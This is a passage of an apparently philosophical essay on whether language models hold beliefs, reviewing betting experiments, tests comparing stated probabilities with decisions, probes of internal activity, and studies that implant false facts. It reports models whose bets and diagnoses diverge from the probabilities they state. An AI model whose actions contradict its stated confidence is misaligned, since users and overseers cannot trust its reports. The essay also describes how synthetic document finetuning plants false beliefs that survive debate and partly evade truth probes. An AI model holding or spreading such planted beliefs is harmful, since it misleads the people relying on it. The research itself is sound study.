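0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points,

and declining earns nothing. A model that only wanted points would accept at any probability above one third. Does the refusal count against the belief*?

One refusal shows very little, because these models' outputs vary at random. Even with β at 3 and the threshold at one third, the model would decline the bet about once in 28 attempts. If a model usually declines, the obvious excuse is caution. If it weighted each point lost four times as heavily as a point won, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, and declining would make sense. This excuse resembles Joe's stinginess, since it explains the refusal by the model's preferences and leaves its degree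 of belief unchanged.

Like Joe's stinginess, caution also has consequences that an attributor can check. The table shows them for a model that states 60 per cent.

| Points won if the patient is ill (1 lost if not) | Expected gain at 60% | Lowest probability at which to accept, counting points equally | The same, counting losses fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 20% | 50% |
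| 9 | 5.0 | 10% | 31% |
| 19 | 11.0 | 5% | 17% |

The cautious model should decline the first bet and accept the other three. Caution could excuse declining even the last one only if a lost point mattered more than 28 times as much as a point won, which is hard to believe. The model's developers may instead have trained it to avoid gambling, in which case it should decline bets at any odds but still follow an instruction to screen patients whose risk is at least 33.3 per cent, because that instruction mentions no bet. Avoiding gambling doesn't excuse a model that states a risk of 60 per cent and then doesn't screen, so its decision is more like Joe's sincere statement that he is out of beer.

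Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, and that the strongest model showed little of this difference. They don't say whether caution would justify it. They suggest that weaker models do have degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities. Such a model would be more willing to bet on a patient with a higher risk, as the stereotype of a believer suggests, but its number and its bets wouldn't fit the arithmetic of probability. Many people who say they are 60 per cent sure of something would fail in the same way, and nobody denies that they have beliefs for that reason.

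In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that bets can reveal what a model believes, because nobody can pay a model and it isn't clear that a model would care about money anyway. On this view, a model may refuse a bet only because the points mean nothing to it. This is a strong reason not to read much into one refusal. The objection is weaker against Smolin and Wilder's results, because the most capable models accepted and declined bets roughly as their other answers predicted, even though nobody paid them. Those models apparently treated the points as part of the task, as a person does in a board game.

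### When statements and actions diverge

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) obtained much worse results with bets. They asked seven models how likely various future events were, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told the models the market's probabilities and asked them to bet in line with their own beliefs. A model that states 60 per cent when the market implies 40 should bet that the event will happen. Under every version of the task, each model bet in line with its stated belief at most 79 per cent of the time, and in many tests the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs most of the time.

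Few of the usual excuses explain these bets. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they weren't simply incompetent. Caution would explain a small bet or none, but not a bet on the wrong side. A model might reasonably treat the market's figure as new evidence and revise its estimate. If it moved only part of the way from 60 per cent towards 40, though, it should still bet on the event, and if it moved all the way, it would have no reason to prefer either side.

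Pal and colleagues also gave the models two different goals, one of which rewarded caution, and the directions of a model's bets under the two goals correlated at about 85 to 90 per cent. So something fairly stable was influencing the bets, and it doesn't seem to have been the belief the models reported. An attributor could predict a model's bets from its other bets, but not very well from what it said. This is a mixed case rather like Juliet's, in which sincere statements are a poor guide to everyday reactions.

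They also told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should defend an answer more often when it is more confident in it. On a scale from −1 (the reverse pattern) to 1 (perfect consistency), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, by one measure of confidence. In that test it tended to give in more often when it was more confident, so a nurse who disagreed with it would learn little from seeing it back down.

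All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. Smolin and Wilder's comparison suggests that newer models would do better, but its bets had fixed stakes and no market for the models to disagree with, so the improvement may not carry over.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in some, but not all, of the patients whose risk it puts at 30 per cent. If that figure reflects all the information the model has, the diagnosed and undiagnosed patients should be ill equally often. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. Caution alone can't explain this difference, because it may lead a model to make fewer diagnoses but wouldn't help it pick out the patients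 who are ill.

They ran this test on four medical tasks with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, and asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed. Knowing Llama's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15 per cent on average. For the other three models the reduction was about 5 or 6 per cent, and for two of them the margin of error includes zero.

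The second part of the test is whether a model's choices move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of the requirement, and one, Llama on children with fever, failed.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both parts behaves exactly like some roughly rational decision-maker who believes what the model reports. They add that this is closer to failing to refute the report than to confirming it. For example, a model could pass even if it halved every probability before stating it. If it turned 60 per cent into 30, the 30 would carry just as much information, and its choices would still rise with the stated number. Smolin and Wilder can't rule this out either, because they take the scale of z from the stated probability. However, such a model would appear to ignore the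 thresholds in its instructions.

Other researchers compare a model's stated probabilities with each other instead of with its decisions. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability, in some of the same ways as people's judgments. Smolin and Wilder cite both this paper and Chen and colleagues (2026) on this point. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found frequent violations when the probabilities came from separate conversations, but stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Yamin and colleagues tested one rule of probability and found that the models whose decisions best fitted their statements did not necessarily obey it.

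How much violating the probability rules matters depends on what one takes belief to involve. Obeying them is an ideal of rationality, and on Schwitzgebel's account it would count towards having a belief only if people regarded it as characteristic of a believer. Few people would stop saying that Joe thinks there is probably beer in his fridge just because his estimates for the different brands added up to more than 100 per cent.

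### Facts that researchers implant

Asking about a patient's risk in sixteen ways doesn't test most of what people expect of a believer, such as drawing distant conclusions from the belief and keeping it in an argument. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested more of this by giving models false beliefs and examining how deeply the models held them. One was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is about 350°F.

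They tried three ways of implanting such facts. The first was to assert the fact persuasively in the model's opening instructions, and the second was to edit the parts of the network that store it. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbooks and news stories in which the fact is true. In most experiments they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts that ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities.

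To test whether the model used the false fact, the researchers set tasks that depended on it but didn't mention it. For the cake example, these included writing software for a smart oven and estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the instructions and the invented documents generally led the model to apply the false fact in such tasks, but editing the network mostly didn't.

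The instructions worked much less well under pressure. In some tests, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In others, they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The model often gave up a fact that came from its instructions but usually kept one that came from the documents. In the debates it sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Asking the model to reason for longer had almost no effect on whether it kept the facts from the documents.

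The instructed model resembles the chatbot playing a careless pharmacist, since its instructions can explain its outputs even if it never believed* the fact.

Documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on an inverse *cube* law of gravity, the model used this law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. This resembles Roshini, who endorses a faulty definition of prime numbers until something reminds her of the exception. Whether to say that the model believes* the inverse cube law depends on the purpose. The model will get orbits wrong, which matters to someone using it to calculate them but not to someone using it to check a textbook.

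*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had trained on narrow data to study some unusual trait often did, including on questions about AI safety and their own introspection. This suggests that a model may be a poor example of a believer because of how researchers prepared it, and that an ordinary model might do better. It doesn't show that Slocum and colleagues' models were similarly incoherent, since many of the implanted facts survived a debate.

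### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside a model, partly because they distrust bets and partly because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal activity far more easily than a person's. They propose four standards for deciding whether something a probe has found is like a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

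- *Accuracy*: the probe's readings should be mostly right about claims on which the model ought to be right, because true beliefs should help to explain its success.
- *Coherence*: the readings should be roughly consistent, should stay the same when someone rephrases a claim, and should extend to combinations of claims.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
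- *Use*: the model should rely on what the probe has found when it produces its output.

They argue that accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they examined probes that had classified simple statements as true or false with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Many properties could do so, such as being accepted by most Westerners, and a probe for that property could also be fairly coherent.

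Use is the hardest standard to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers alter its internal activity so that the model marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends holding up a newspaper, it was probably relying on the activity they altered. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that little is known about how a model combines its beliefs with other influences on its output, so researchers often can't tell what change to expect.

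In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used probes to apply the four standards. They found that in large models the probes were highly sensitive to truth, and pushing a model's activity in the direction a probe had identified reliably changed the model's behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that held across subjects, which supports uniformity. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. The results on use are the most important, because Herrmann and Levinstein had shown how easily a probe can succeed by accident. The moderate coherence leaves room for much of what Schwitzgebel would call in-between belief.

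Slocum and colleagues found that internal and behavioural tests can disagree. Their standard truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true, including facts that came only from the model's instructions, even though the model readily abandoned those facts in argument. Stricter probes, trained to find any feature that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, picked out most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones that came from documents. They warn that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the implanted facts just because a probe can distinguish them from genuine knowledge. For example, the invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might have detected that.

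### Evidence of a pattern and evidence of a cause

A dispositionalist who wants to know whether a model believes* something can treat Smolin and Wilder's results as direct evidence, because the sixteen answers are some of the dispositions in question. For her, z is a convenient summary and need not correspond to anything inside the model. She would treat a probe as Schwitzgebel treats Andi's brain scan, and would deny the belief*, whatever the probe found, if the model never relied on the claim in anything it wrote. The steering experiments are still useful to her, because if one internal feature influences many outputs, the pattern is more likely to hold in untested situations.

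A representationalist will find Smolin and Wilder's results encouraging but inconclusive. Each of the sixteen questions includes the patient's full profile, so a model could assess the risk afresh each time and give similar answers only because the profile is the same. Two doctors with the same training who read the same notes will often agree in this way, without a single stored judgement guiding them both. Models seem to do some of this, since a new passage of reasoning often led to a different probability. Mendozza and Søgaard's experiments are better evidence for a representationalist, because they concern something inside the model that affects what it does. But a direction that marks claims as true does not by itself represent any particular claim. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think that beliefs have parts as sentences do, would also want to know how the model represents the patient,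 the kidneys and the disease.

The tasks are also narrow. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the threshold in each question could pass Smolin and Wilder's test perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that it believed the patient was ill. A dispositionalist can explain why, since the spreadsheet does nothing else that people expect of someone with that belief. A language model can do far more, but the test doesn't cover those other abilities. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that people use these models for much more than decisions about a single yes-or-no unknown, and they propose studying tasks with more than one decision.

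Slocum and colleagues' smart oven test comes closer to everyday belief, because nobody asks the model what temperature cakes need. A similar test for the chatbot that warned about ibuprofen would be to have it program a pharmacy's website to suggest painkillers to customers who take warfarin, and see whether the site suggests ibuprofen.
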